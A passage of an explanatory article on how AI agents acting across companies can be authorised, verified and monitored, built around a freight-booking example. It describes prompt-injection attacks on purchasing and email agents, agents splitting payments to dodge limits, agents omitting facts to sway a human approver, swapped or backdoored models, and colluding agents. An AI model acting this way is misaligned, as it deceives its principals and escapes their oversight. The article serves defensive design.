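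*SPIFFE*, a standard for identifying running programs, solves a narrower problem. A component of the company's infrastructure checks where and how a program is running and issues it a short-lived certificate for a name such as "spiffe://freight-company/booking-agent". The program proves the name is its own with the matching private key. Uber, Stripe and Netflix run SPIFFE in production, according to Prakash. The carrier would reliably learn which program was asking, but nothing about the manager's permission.

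Proof of possession works only while the key stays secret. An attacker could use prompt injection to ask the agent to reveal whatever is in its input, so Kasselman and colleagues want the language model to have no access to credentials. Ganesan goes further and proposes putting the keys in secure hardware controlled by a separate program. The person in charge signs the agent's limits with a passkey. The software that runs the agent, rather than the model, supplies the address of the service for each signature. An agent that follows a hidden link to an attacker's site then has no key that works there. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

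### AIP and its measured cost

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and comes closest to the freight example. The person or system that starts a job signs the first block of an "invocation-bound capability token". This block sets the initial permissions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates work adds and signs a block with narrower permissions and a reason for the delegation. In one example, a coordinating agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It lets a research agent search and browse with a budget of $0.50, and the research agent lets a temporary agent only search, with a budget of $0.10. The last agent can add a block that reports its result, but this is only its own account of the work.

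Prakash measured the tokens' size and processing time on one Apple computer. A token for a single step takes up 356 bytes, and software written in Rust checks it in 0.05 milliseconds. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. With five delegations, the token reaches about 2.4 kilobytes at most, and checking it still takes less than a millisecond. In a complete job, in which one agent delegated to another and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and checking the tokens took 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%.

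These measurements cover only ten complete jobs, and they exclude network delays because the tool calls ran between programs on one machine. Even so, signatures took so much less time than the language model that computing time is a poor argument against signed delegation. Distributing keys, withdrawing grants and persuading other companies to check them are harder problems, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

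Prakash also ran six kinds of attack 100 times each. A system without signatures stopped none of them, ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds, and AIP stopped all six. AIP's 600 out of 600 is little stronger evidence than six out of six, because repeating an attack on the same software mostly repeats the same test. The two kinds that only AIP stopped broke its limit on the number of delegations and its requirement to give a reason, rules that ordinary signed tokens do not have. An attacker can meet the requirement to give a reason by writing any text.

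Set against the four refusals in the freight example, AIP does less well:

- It refuses an expired token.
- It rejects a delegation that raises the budget. But a budget is a ceiling for one token, and AIP leaves it to the surrounding software to add up what an agent has spent.
- It does not by itself stop someone from replaying a token that is still valid. Prakash relies on the security of the connection for that.
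- In the published walkthrough, the receiving server checks the token but does not ask the agent to sign the call. A thief with a copy could probably use it until it expired, unless the connection prevented this.

Revocation is also missing in practice. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, and none of the published software checks a list of withdrawn keys. If the manager cancels the purchase at 10:05, a token valid until 10:50 still works for 45 minutes. A different draft hosted by the IETF (2026), also named Agent Identity Protocol, has a registry validate every token at every interaction and requires a live revocation check for sensitive operations. This reduces the 45 minutes to almost nothing, but the carrier cannot check any tokens when the registry is offline.

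Prakash describes attenuation as a cryptographic guarantee, but it also depends on the receiving software. The signatures prevent anyone from deleting a limit, and the software still has to apply it. A carrier whose software skips that step will accept any request, whatever the limits. Prakash does assume a correct verifier.

A company using AIP publishes its agent's public key, the root key, on its website in a document signed with that key. An attacker who takes over the site could publish a new key and sign the new document with it, and only a carrier that already knew the old key could detect the forgery. Prakash's other claim, that the signature exposes a forgery even after such a takeover, therefore holds only for those carriers. This is why the freight example starts with a key from the contract.

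### Proof for a single request

In the freight example, the last signature ties the evidence to one booking. But the carrier can also read the manager's grant, including the €5,000 ceiling, and the manager may not want a supplier to know how much the company will spend. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, an agent can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that the booking is within the company's rules without revealing the rules' private inputs.

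*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines *authorisation evidence* as proof that a particular request satisfies the policy that applies to it. The paper distinguishes this from evidence of who the agent is and from execution evidence, which is proof of what action was actually carried out.

Their definition uses hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The agent publishes a statement x and keeps private data w to itself:

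- x = (agent's identifier, hash of the request, hash of the context, policy version, one-time number, time)
- w = (agent's secret key, a random value, private attributes, full request, full context)

The relation R(x, w) holds if four conditions are all true:

- *Principal:* the secret key and random value produce the agent's identifier.
- *Request:* the full request produces the published request hash.
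- *Context:* the full context produces the published context hash.
- *Policy:* the private attributes, the request and the context together satisfy the policy.

The context covers circumstances that may affect the decision, such as the risk level or whether the system is for testing. The agent generates a proof that it knows some w for which the relation holds. The verifier checks the proof against x without seeing w. It also checks that the one-time number is unused and the time is recent, because a proof cannot show what the verifier has received before.

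Each condition prevents a different problem. Without the principal, a rival freight company could copy the proof and use it under its own name. Without the request, a proof for the €800 booking would also work for one at €1,200. Without the context, a proof made for a test system might work on the live one. Without the policy condition, the proof would show who was asking and for what, but not whether the rules allowed it.

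The statement must also include the policy version, or an agent could present a proof made under last year's looser rules as if it satisfied the current ones. The one-time number has to be in the statement too, because otherwise a thief could attach a new number to an old proof. As with A2A's agent cards, both sides first have to put the request into the same standard form.

The proof can hide different things from different recipients. The carrier needs the full request to make the booking, and it can compute the request hash from the booking and check that it matches the proof. The proof can still usefully hide attributes, such as the manager's spending limit or the freight agent's internal risk rating. A gateway that approves requests without carrying them out would not need to see the attributes or the booking.

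But none of the definition's four conditions requires anyone to have vouched for the private attributes. If the policy is "the amount must not exceed the agent's limit", the freight agent could prove compliance using a limit it had made up. Unless the policy also checks the manager's signature on that limit, which seems possible to add, the proof gives the carrier little reason to believe that the manager agreed to anything.

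Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype and are candid about how much of the definition it covers.

| What the proof should establish | In the prototype |
|---|---|
| Which agent is asking | Yes |
| Which request it is making | Yes for a whole plan, but without separate parts for action and resource |
| That the request satisfies the policy | Yes, for rules built into the proof program |
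| Which policy version applies | No, the version is not part of the published statement |
| That nobody has used the proof before | Yes, through a list that the gateway keeps |
| That private attributes stay private | Yes, if the assumptions of the proof system hold |
| In what context | No |
| That the approved action is the one carried out | No |

The last row is a gap that no proof made before the action can close.

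Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the private data took 62 milliseconds, generating the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the program again for each command, so they aren't directly comparable with AIP's fractions of a millisecond. At that speed, separate proofs for 20 tool calls would add about 14 seconds to a job. One proof for the whole plan would add less than a second but would be less specific about each action.

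The proof program may be too small to guarantee request binding. It consists of 531 arithmetic conditions, but computing SHA-256, the hash function that the paper uses for plans, normally takes tens of thousands. The program therefore probably doesn't compute the hash itself, in which case the proof doesn't guarantee that the plan tested against the policy is the plan behind the published hash. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that no independent expert has audited the program.

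The method has other practical limits. Someone has to generate its starting parameters and then destroy the secret values used, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Changing the built-in rules means compiling a new program. Most importantly for the freight example, the definition covers only one agent and one gateway. To cover a chain of companies, it would also have to require that each agent's permissions be no wider than the previous agent's, an extension Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave for future work. Today an ordinary chain of signatures handles the freight booking better, but the manager has to reveal the €5,000 limit.

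### What standards and products provide so far

Companies can already get signed identities for their agents. Version 1.0 of A2A lets publishers sign their agents' cards, and AGNTCY has released "badges", signed credentials that contain an agent's description and that another company can verify without a prior relationship.

Registration between companies is also getting easier. Traditionally, the freight company would register its agent with each partner's authorisation server and exchange a secret with it. The July 2026 version of MCP recommends an IETF draft that instead lets an agent use a web address as its identifier and publish its public key there. This helps the carrier find out who is asking.

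Permission is less advanced. AGNTCY's *task-based access control* lets an administrator write rules that allow, deny or require approval for calls to named tools, such as one that searches a Gmail inbox. The software applies the rules at each call, so a change can take effect on the next one. Despite the name, these are standing permissions that apply to the agent whatever task it is working on.

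A more basic difficulty in checks between agents is identifying the requested operation. An MCP call contains the name of a tool, which a rule can match, but an A2A message has no such field, so the receiving agent has to work out from free text what the sender wants. Even with a valid freight grant, a carrier using A2A might have to let a language model decide whether "please sort out the Hamburg delivery" falls under "book one shipment". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the sender's permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain permissions by claiming them.

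AGNTCY says three pieces are still missing: the declaration, a link between a person's approval and A2A's paused tasks, and a standard format for the resulting permission. That permission would specify the agent's identity, the task number, the allowed actions, limits on delegation and a short lifetime, and the agent would have to prove that it held the right key. AGNTCY has published an example of such a permission but does not issue any. Two companies could therefore build the freight grant themselves, but no common standard provides it yet.

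The most broadly supported work at the IETF is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. By 9 September 2026, the working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so it is an official part of the group's work but not an approved standard. The July version mostly combines existing standards. Under it, every agent should have a unique identifier, short-lived credentials tied to a key, and OAuth tokens for its permissions. It also allows signatures over individual web requests, which would give the carrier in the freight example the proof of possession. It treats fixed API keys as bad practice because they are bearer secrets that carry no identity and usually last a long time.

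The same draft also requires tamper-evident audit logs of every authorisation decision, so it relies on monitoring as well as proof. It does not provide a common format for policies or a way to turn "restock the packaging, cheaply" into specific permissions, and the manager would need both. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from an Anthropic employee, adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Prakash's design is also at the IETF, as an individual proposal called *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*. Two unrelated drafts share this name, which suggests how unsettled the field is.

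Use lags well behind these documents. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. The two results may be compatible, because a server can need a key for the service behind it while accepting calls from anyone. Both results are second-hand, and both count servers rather than traffic, so a rarely used server may count as much as a busy one.

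The fixed keys often leak. A survey of public GitHub code, which Ganesan also cites, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

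## What a valid proof leaves open

If the missing standards arrived, nobody's keys leaked, and every carrier ran all eight checks on every booking, the €1,200 booking would fail everywhere. But there are at least six ways an agent could pass every check and still do something its principal didn't want. More cryptography would help with some of them.

### A misled agent signs with its own key

In the toner example, the purchasing agent read hidden text on a supplier's page and signed an order for €3,000 of toner. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of prompt injection as a misuse of authority. The agent is allowed to read the page, but whoever wrote the hidden text has no right to spend the manager's money. The model receives both the manager's instructions and the page as text, and if it follows the page, it uses the authority the manager gave it. The possible damage therefore depends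 much more on what the agent is allowed to do at that moment than on how clever the hidden text is.

This is a version of an older problem, named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A deputy here is a program that acts for other people but has its own permissions. Suppose a program on a shared computer has permission to write to the accounts file because it charges users for its work. A user without that permission tells the program to save its results there, and the program overwrites the accounts. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the program may write to the file, not whose request the program is carrying out.

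The paper's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", points to a remedy. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it. The user would have to hand the program a capability for the chosen file, and a user with no right to the accounts file could not hand over a capability for it. According to Surapani and colleagues, this design rules out the confused deputy, but they found no agent framework that applies it all the way from the user to the last tool. Capabilities would also do little in the toner case, because the purchasing agent needs the right to order from that supplier to do its job, and the attacker used that right.

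Signed grants have the same strength and weakness. In an example from the review, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the finance agent pays. If the finance agent had demanded a signed grant for the payment, it would have received none, whereas the toner supplier would have received a valid one. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key holder signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the particular result, and they don't think more cryptography can prove intent.

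An enforcement point can use information that a signature lacks, such as where an instruction came from. In another of the review's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The software labels the invitation as untrusted when it enters the model's input. Even if no component recognises the invitation as an attack, the enforcement point refuses any attempt by the assistant to look up the salary or send the email, because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted text.

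Where a rule is enforced affects what it can block. A gateway in front of the email service would receive a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through. A guard inside the agent's software has the labels, but a helper agent that contacts the email service directly would bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers.

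The same labels could hold the toner order until the manager approved it, but this would interrupt most ordinary purchases, as would a ban on ordering after reading an outside page. Filters that search for hidden instructions interrupt less work but miss some attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

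### The action differs from the approved request

The carrier's agent might correctly check a signed request for €800, and then a fault in the carrier's booking software might charge €900. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that circumstances can also change while the request stays the same. The manager's company might remove the carrier from its list between the check and the charge. Their shortcut of using one proof for a whole plan makes such changes more likely, because more time passes between the proof and the last step.

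Here the manager's company would want execution evidence, which is harder to produce than authorisation evidence. A request is data that exists before the check, so an agent can hash and sign it. The action comes later, often inside another company's systems, and someone must be able to observe it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest secure hardware that reports which code ran, or signed receipts for completed actions. Both require the manager's company to trust someone else, either the hardware maker or whoever issues the receipt. A carrier's signed receipt for €800 proves that the carrier issued it, but not that the transaction it records took place.

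*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compares ways to check whether an agent ran the model it claims to use.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The declared code ran | Most online model services don't offer it |
| Replay | The declared model gives a similar answer to the same input | Running the same version of the model again |
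| Private proof about a replay | The two answers are similar, without revealing either | About 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters, and trust in whoever ran the replay |
| Proof of the model's whole calculation | The declared model produced this answer | About 120 seconds per interaction |

Replay works only if a model gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou ran nine models with their randomness setting at zero and measured how often two answers had the same character in the same position, as a share of the longer answer's length. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched itself at 98.7% of positions on average, and Kimi K2.5 at 16.9%. Answers from different models matched at 11.4%. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that Haiku did not produce an answer, but weak evidence that Kimi did not. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine and may behave differently.

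Checking a sample also leaves room for rare misbehaviour. If a substituted model passes *n* random checks, Zhou shows with 99% confidence that it diverges noticeably on at most this share of similar requests:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 50 checks, that is about 9%. An agent that misbehaves on one request in 1,000 would pass all 50 checks about 95% of the time. In experiments with three small models, replay did much better than this limit suggests. It caught altered versions at least 90% of the time in every configuration, because training a hidden behaviour into the models had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou acknowledges that stealthier alterations may be possible.

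None of these methods shows what the carrier charged, but a bank statement does, and it comes from a party that had no part in the booking. The company's payment service could prevent the overcharge by taking the amount from the signed request and refusing to pay any other. Putting the check and the payment in one component removes most of the uncertainty about the money, but somebody still has to confirm that the parcel arrived.

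### The agent's tools change after the grant

A grant identifies an agent by its key, which stays the same when the agent gains a tool. In one of Zhou's examples, a company certifies an agent to write and test code. The agent later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials still work. An attacker could also replace a tool's code while keeping its name and version number.

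Zhou's answer is the *capability-bound certificate*, which contains the agent's public key, the model it runs, limits on delegation and a hash of its tools:

H = SHA-256(list of every tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

The list has a fixed order and format. Before allowing access, the verifier computes the hash of the agent's current tools and compares it with the one in the certificate. If they differ, it denies access, and a person or organisation has to authorise the new set of tools. Conversations aren't part of the list, so a new message from the user doesn't invalidate the certificate.

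In this case more cryptography does close much of the gap, but it leaves some openings:

- If a tool is closed-source, the hash covers only its public description, so its provider can change the code unnoticed.
- If an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, the hash stays the same whatever code it runs.
- To avoid a new certificate for every update, Zhou suggests entries such as "any 2.x version" of a search tool. These let in new code without a fresh decision by anyone, which weakens the purpose of the hash.

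The comparison also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. A compromised agent could submit the old list, so a component outside the agent should compile the current one. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a proxy between the agent and its tools runs the checks, which makes the proxy an enforcement point.

The measured delays are short. Checking a certificate chain takes about 0.1 milliseconds, or 13.8 milliseconds with a method that hides parts of the certificate from other companies. In a job that five agents completed with real calls to Claude, all the checks and signed records together took about 10 milliseconds out of 60 seconds, less than 0.02%. Writing the records accounted for most of that. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, and neither OAuth nor ordinary tracing detected any. But the attacks target the properties that the system checks, so this result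 mainly confirms that the software does what Zhou designed it to do.

Zhou also proves a *chain verifiability theorem* about answers that pass from one agent to the next. Let v₀ be the person who starts a job and v₁, v₂, …, vₙ the agents in order. If vₖ is the first agent that offers no way to verify which model produced its answer, nobody can trace any later agent's answer back to a legitimate computation that began with v₀, even if that later agent's own work is fully verifiable, because vₖ may have run any model. Replaying vₖ₊₁ shows that it processed its input correctly, but that input came from vₖ, and the same uncertainty applies to every agent after it.

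If nobody can verify the freight agent's claim that a route through Hamburg is cheapest, for example, the carrier's agent can prove only that it handled the claim correctly. The theorem doesn't affect signed grants, so the carrier can still verify the €800 limit, however unpredictable the freight agent's model is. When an agent in the middle of a chain can't be verified, Zhou proposes adding a check at that point, such as a person, secure hardware or a second run.

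Zhou's guarantees assume that attackers can take over agents but not the people, companies or certificate issuers above them, and that nobody can break the signatures or hashes. Replay also requires that the sender sign a record of the input and that the ledger's operator omit no records. The wording of Zhou's paper differs between versions. The measurements and the theorem as stated above come from the second, and a later revision may change them.

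### An authentic agent makes a false statement

Suppose the freight agent signs a message falsely saying that the carrier passed its last safety inspection. The signature proves that the freight agent made the statement. Zhou notes that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run anything internally and sign the output, and every signature check will pass.

Replay can expose some of these cases. In one staged attack, an analysis agent had the correct certificate but returned text that the attacker had supplied. When Zhou replayed the declared model, its answer did not match that text, so the system flagged it. But replay only tests whether a statement came from the model, and the model can be wrong. If it misread the inspection report once, it will probably misread it again. The toner order would probably pass too, because the recorded input includes the supplier's page and an honest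 replay could follow the same hidden text.

A statement can also mislead without containing anything false. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from a market research firm, describes a hypothetical agent that must ask a procurement manager to approve a vendor. The agent reports that the vendor has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves based on those facts, and a signature on that approval would be genuine. Human approval is one of the stronger controls an organisation has, but the agent has weakened it by choosing what the manager reads.

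More cryptography can protect individual facts. If the auditor signs the audit result, the agent can't change "failed" to "passed", but it can still leave the result out. To prevent that, an enforcement point could refuse to forward any vendor request that lacks a recent signed audit and a search for lawsuits. This works only for facts that someone thought to require. Forrester wants governance tools to verify that decision-makers receive complete information, and considers the problem unsolved.

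Monitoring lets the company compare an agent's statements with what happens later. If shipments keep arriving damaged from carriers that the agent described as reliable, the company has grounds to investigate, and the signatures make it hard for the freight company to deny what its agent said.

### Permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the purchasing agent signs seven freight grants of €800, each for a different carrier. Every carrier finds that €800 is less than €5,000 and accepts its booking. Together they charge 7 × €800 = €5,600. Attenuation compares each grant with the one it came from, but it doesn't compare the seven grants with one another. If G is the manager's limit and g₁ to g₇ are the freight grants, then:

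gᵢ ≤ G for every i does not imply g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇ ≤ G

Something has to keep a running total of the amounts granted. This could be a company server that issues every grant, as in OAuth token exchange. If the server subtracted €800 from the budget for each grant, it would stop after six, with €200 left, but money reserved for one carrier wouldn't be available for another. The purchasing agent shouldn't keep the total, because hidden text might cause it to sign a seventh grant.

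Forrester describes a similar problem with a limit of $1,000 per transaction. An agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes. Some vendors of process software tie payments to an invoice number and allow only one payment process for each invoice, so splitting the payment no longer gets around the limit. This check works without analyzing the agent's plan, but it depends on a reliable invoice number, and a supplier that divided one bill into five invoices could probably defeat it.

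The total information an agent gathers is much harder to control. In another of Forrester's examples, a support agent may look up individual customer records. It makes 200 permitted queries and compiles the results into a customer database that no employee has the right to export. A counter could stop the agent after 50 records a day, but the number of records is only a rough measure of what the agent learns. Two queries can reveal one person's salary even if neither is about a single person. If the salaries of ten employees total €500,000 and those of nine of them total €440,000, the tenth earns €60,000.

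The September 2026 review by Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements. The requirement met least well was limiting the combined use of information to what the task needs. Eight kinds did nothing towards it, and the other two, which record where information came from or restrict where it may go, were rated "partial". The finding concerns information, so it doesn't mean that spending limits are unsolved. The authors also caution that a gap in their 89 sources doesn't prove that no solution exists elsewhere.

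According to the review, checks of single calls can't detect these violations, and only a later audit can. So monitoring is currently the main way to protect information, although it comes too late to undo a disclosure.

### Agents with valid identities act together

Several agents can also break a rule together that none of them breaks alone. In Forrester's example, company policy allows one message per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, write to the same customer on the same day without coordinating. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the customer receives five messages.

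Cryptographic checks can prevent one form of deliberate cooperation. Zhou's system evaluates every certificate separately, so two agents with low privileges can't combine their certificates to open something that neither may open alone. In symbols:

Access(A and B together) = Access(A) ∪ Access(B)

But agents' combined permissions can be dangerous even when each agent stays within its own. If agent A may read customer records and agent B may email outsiders, A can pass the records to B, and B can email them to outsiders. Every check succeeds unless the agents' grants restrict what they pass to each other.

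Agents can also cooperate across companies. Suppose agents from three freight companies exchange messages before bidding and, without being told to, all quote €800 for a shipment that would otherwise have cost €650. Each agent is authorized to quote a price and signs its quote. The carrier and the manager's company would find nothing wrong with the grants, because the harm comes from an agreement that isn't part of any request.

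An outsider can also start the cooperation. Surapani and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent like a computer worm, while each agent remained authenticated.

Stronger identities help investigators determine which agents took part, and signed grants can restrict which agents may contact each other. But to stop the five messages, the company needs a shared record of customer contacts that every agent's request must be checked against. To stop the leak, the untrusted or confidential label must stay with the data when it moves from A to B. Detecting the inflated quotes requires comparing bids with each other and over time, and proving an agreement requires messages held in three other companies' logs. Surapani and colleagues rate the ability to combine audit records as nonexistent in an arrangement where agents from separate companies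 work together.

### Could verification replace monitoring?

A cryptographic check can use only what the verifier has: keys, grants, the request, the time and any records it keeps. If a wanted action and an unwanted one produce identical inputs, the check has to treat them the same way. In the toner example, the purchasing agent could have sent the supplier exactly the same order if the manager had wanted €3,000 of toner, so a better signature would not distinguish the two cases. The supplier would need extra information, such as a label showing that the order came from untrusted text, or a phone call to the manager.

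So verification can't fully replace monitoring either. It can replace some monitoring where someone can state a limit in advance and a trusted component can test it, as with a changed tool or a spending total. In those cases verification is the better control because it blocks a transaction before any money moves. It has no comparable test for whether a statement is true or whether three quotes reflect a secret agreement.

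Verification also relies on monitoring to stay trustworthy. A stolen key produces valid signatures until someone notices the theft and revokes the key. Surapani and colleagues list leaked credentials, abnormal call patterns and detected prompt injections among the reasons for revocation. An organisation that doesn't monitor its agents is unlikely to notice any of these in time.

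## The argument that observation cannot replace proof, premise by premise

Companies that sell verification usually argue the converse, that monitoring can't replace it. Applied to the carrier that receives a booking request, their argument has four premises:

1. A company's log of its own agents' actions is evidence mainly to that company.
2. An agent that receives a request has to decide whether to accept it before it acts.
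3. At that moment it cannot see the other side's monitoring, or has no reason to trust it.
4. Only evidence that the requester cannot forge separates a true claim of authority from a false one.

If all four premises are true, the carrier can't use monitoring to distinguish the €800 booking that the manager's company approved from the €1,200 booking that nobody approved. The argument covers requests from other parties' agents. It doesn't apply to the toner order, where the purchasing agent had permission.

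Several proponents of this argument sell the remedy they propose. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, by the zero-knowledge proof developer o1Labs, argues that a log is a system's own report of its behaviour, so a manipulated system tends to leave a log in which nothing looks wrong. Strata, an identity software company, uses the slogan "Logs Lie. Cryptography Doesn't" and points out that a junior developer can change "unauthorized" to "authorized" in a log file with one command. In *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Garden asks how anyone would know that the monitoring system had applied its rules as claimed. His company, Mnemom, sells a gateway that monitors agents' reasoning, signs the results and can block requests, so his own product combines monitoring with verification.

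Others have a less obvious stake in the argument. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that a company can monitor an agent on its own platform but may lose track of who is accountable once the agent acts elsewhere. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández present their case for cryptographic authorisation as a hypothesis that others could refute.

### Who has to believe the log

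o1Labs gives the example of a fund whose trading agent must obey an investor's limits. At the end of the quarter the investor asks whether it obeyed them throughout. The fund won't reveal its positions, because the investor also backs its competitors, so it sends a report that it wrote about itself. The report may be accurate, but the investor has only the fund's word for it.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that observation is weak because the code that misbehaves also writes the record, and the company running the agent can change it before the agent's owner sees it.

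But the company that runs the agents doesn't have to control the log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls for a shared log in which each participant signs the record of what its own agents did and every participant can detect alterations. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft hosted by the IETF, would let outsiders audit records of agents' conversations and make those records hard to disown. Surapani and colleagues describe BlockA2A, which ties records to a ledger so that several companies can check them without relying on a single custodian.

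*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking a log's signatures, and the hashes that link its entries, against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. A company that held the keys and checkpoint itself could rewrite the log and sign the new version.

Logs can therefore convince outsiders. Defenders of the argument reply that shared logs do so with signatures and hashes, so monitoring uses the tools of verification rather than replacing them. That is fair for signed logs, but a bank statement can convince both the manager and the freight company without either checking a signature on each entry, because neither of them writes it. Whether the premise holds for a given record depends on who writes it and what they could gain by changing it.

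Signatures also can't fill gaps in a record. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the way to test a log for missing actions is to compare it with a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. Even then, an action may have bypassed both.

*Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiving party write the record. After accepting a booking, the carrier would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the manager's company could read it, and publish it in a public log. The manager would then find out about the €1,200 booking. This is much better for the manager than a log from the freight company. But the carrier would issue the receipt only after accepting the booking, and a careless carrier might never issue one.

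### Deciding now and settling up later

Bucci and Lu want the receiving system to check authority when the action takes place and to refuse if it can't confirm that authority, even during a network outage. They accept that a small gap remains, because someone may withdraw a grant just as an agent uses it.

Nobody disputes that the carrier must decide before it acts. But if it can undo a booking, it may not need much evidence beforehand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should delegate work, would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, permission would last only as long as the task and might require a person's approval.

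They also describe settling disputes with money held in escrow. The agent that takes on a job first deposits a sum. The job counts as successful unless the client objects within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

Whether it is good enough to settle up later depends on how many requests are unauthorised and how much of the loss the carrier can recover. Let p be the share of bookings that nobody authorised, L the loss from each one, and r the share of that loss the carrier gets back. Then:

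expected loss per booking = p × L × (1 − r)

Suppose L is €800, one booking in 1,000 is unauthorised, and a contract lets the carrier recover 90%. The expected loss is 8 cents per booking. Suppose also that exchanging keys with a partner and maintaining the checks costs €500 a year, or 50 cents per booking if the partner sends 1,000 a year. The carrier is then better off accepting the bookings without the checks and settling any disputes. With strangers, one booking in 100 might be unauthorised and the carrier might recover only 10%. The expected loss would be €7.20 per booking, and the checks would be well worth their cost. The figures are invented, but the answer clearly depends on the relationship between the companies as well as on the technology.

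As in Lampson's retroactive security, the carrier still has to know whom to bill. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, discusses a legal form called an A-corp, which signs every action its agents take. If investigators discovered unauthorised access to a network, they could follow the signature back through the delegation chain to the A-corp and the person behind it, without having to decide whether the agent was still the same one.

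Refunds and liability can therefore replace a signed grant for many reversible actions, but they still require a reliable way to identify the requester. An ordinary account login could provide that for a known partner.

### Monitoring along a chain of companies

The manager's company may monitor its agents well, but the carrier can't see that monitoring. The freight agent could attach a note to its A2A message claiming that its last thousand actions raised no alarms. That note would be extension data, and A2A's guide, which AGNTCY quotes, tells developers to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input.

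Tomašev and colleagues explain why monitoring weakens along a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C:

- A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C, so C may owe it no reports.
- B may not want its client to know who its supplier is.
- The three may use different monitoring systems and have agreed on different levels of detail.
- Each pair may have its own privacy restrictions.

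They suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed summary, with details such as a quality score and the computing time used. A would then be monitoring how well B monitors C. A must trust B's procedures for this to work, perhaps because an independent body has certified them.

Every extra agent adds a summary that could be wrong. If each summary is accurate 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that three in a row are all accurate is 0.95³, or about 86%. For ten, it is about 60%. Signed grants avoid this loss because the carrier reads the manager's original grant instead of the freight agent's summary. However, a longer chain has more keys that someone could steal.

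Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on a client that wants to know what its subcontractors are doing. The carrier instead wants to know what a distant client has approved. Both things are harder to find out because the two ends of the chain have no contract with each other.

A broker could solve much of the carrier's problem. Suppose all three companies use one platform that stores their accounts, grants and spending limits. The carrier can then check with the platform whether the freight agent may make the booking. *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains*, by the AI software vendor DataRobot, gives this sort of role to an authorisation server, which issues identities, exchanges tokens along the chain and decides what each token allows.

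A broker also saves work. If 100 companies each exchanged keys with all the others, they would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 separate arrangements, compared with 100 if they used a broker.

The third premise fails here, because the carrier has good reason to trust a check it didn't perform. The broker can replace the chain of signed grants. But like any enforcement point, it has to identify its callers, and the carrier has to know that the answer came from the broker. Both kinds of identification usually depend on tokens, keys or encrypted connections. The broker also becomes a valuable target for attackers, and it doesn't help with a company that uses a different platform.

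### How hard the evidence must be to forge

The fourth premise is too strong. Evidence is useful to the carrier if an authorised requester is much more likely to have it than an unauthorised one. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if authorised) / P(evidence if unauthorised)

Suppose 99 in 100 bookings are authorised, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of authorisation before the carrier looks at any evidence. Suppose also that an authorised requester can always provide the evidence.

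| Evidence | Chance that an unauthorised requester can provide it | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A note from the requester that its monitoring found no problems | 1 in 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Confirmation from the manager by phone, on a number already on file | 1 in 20 | 1,980 to 1 |
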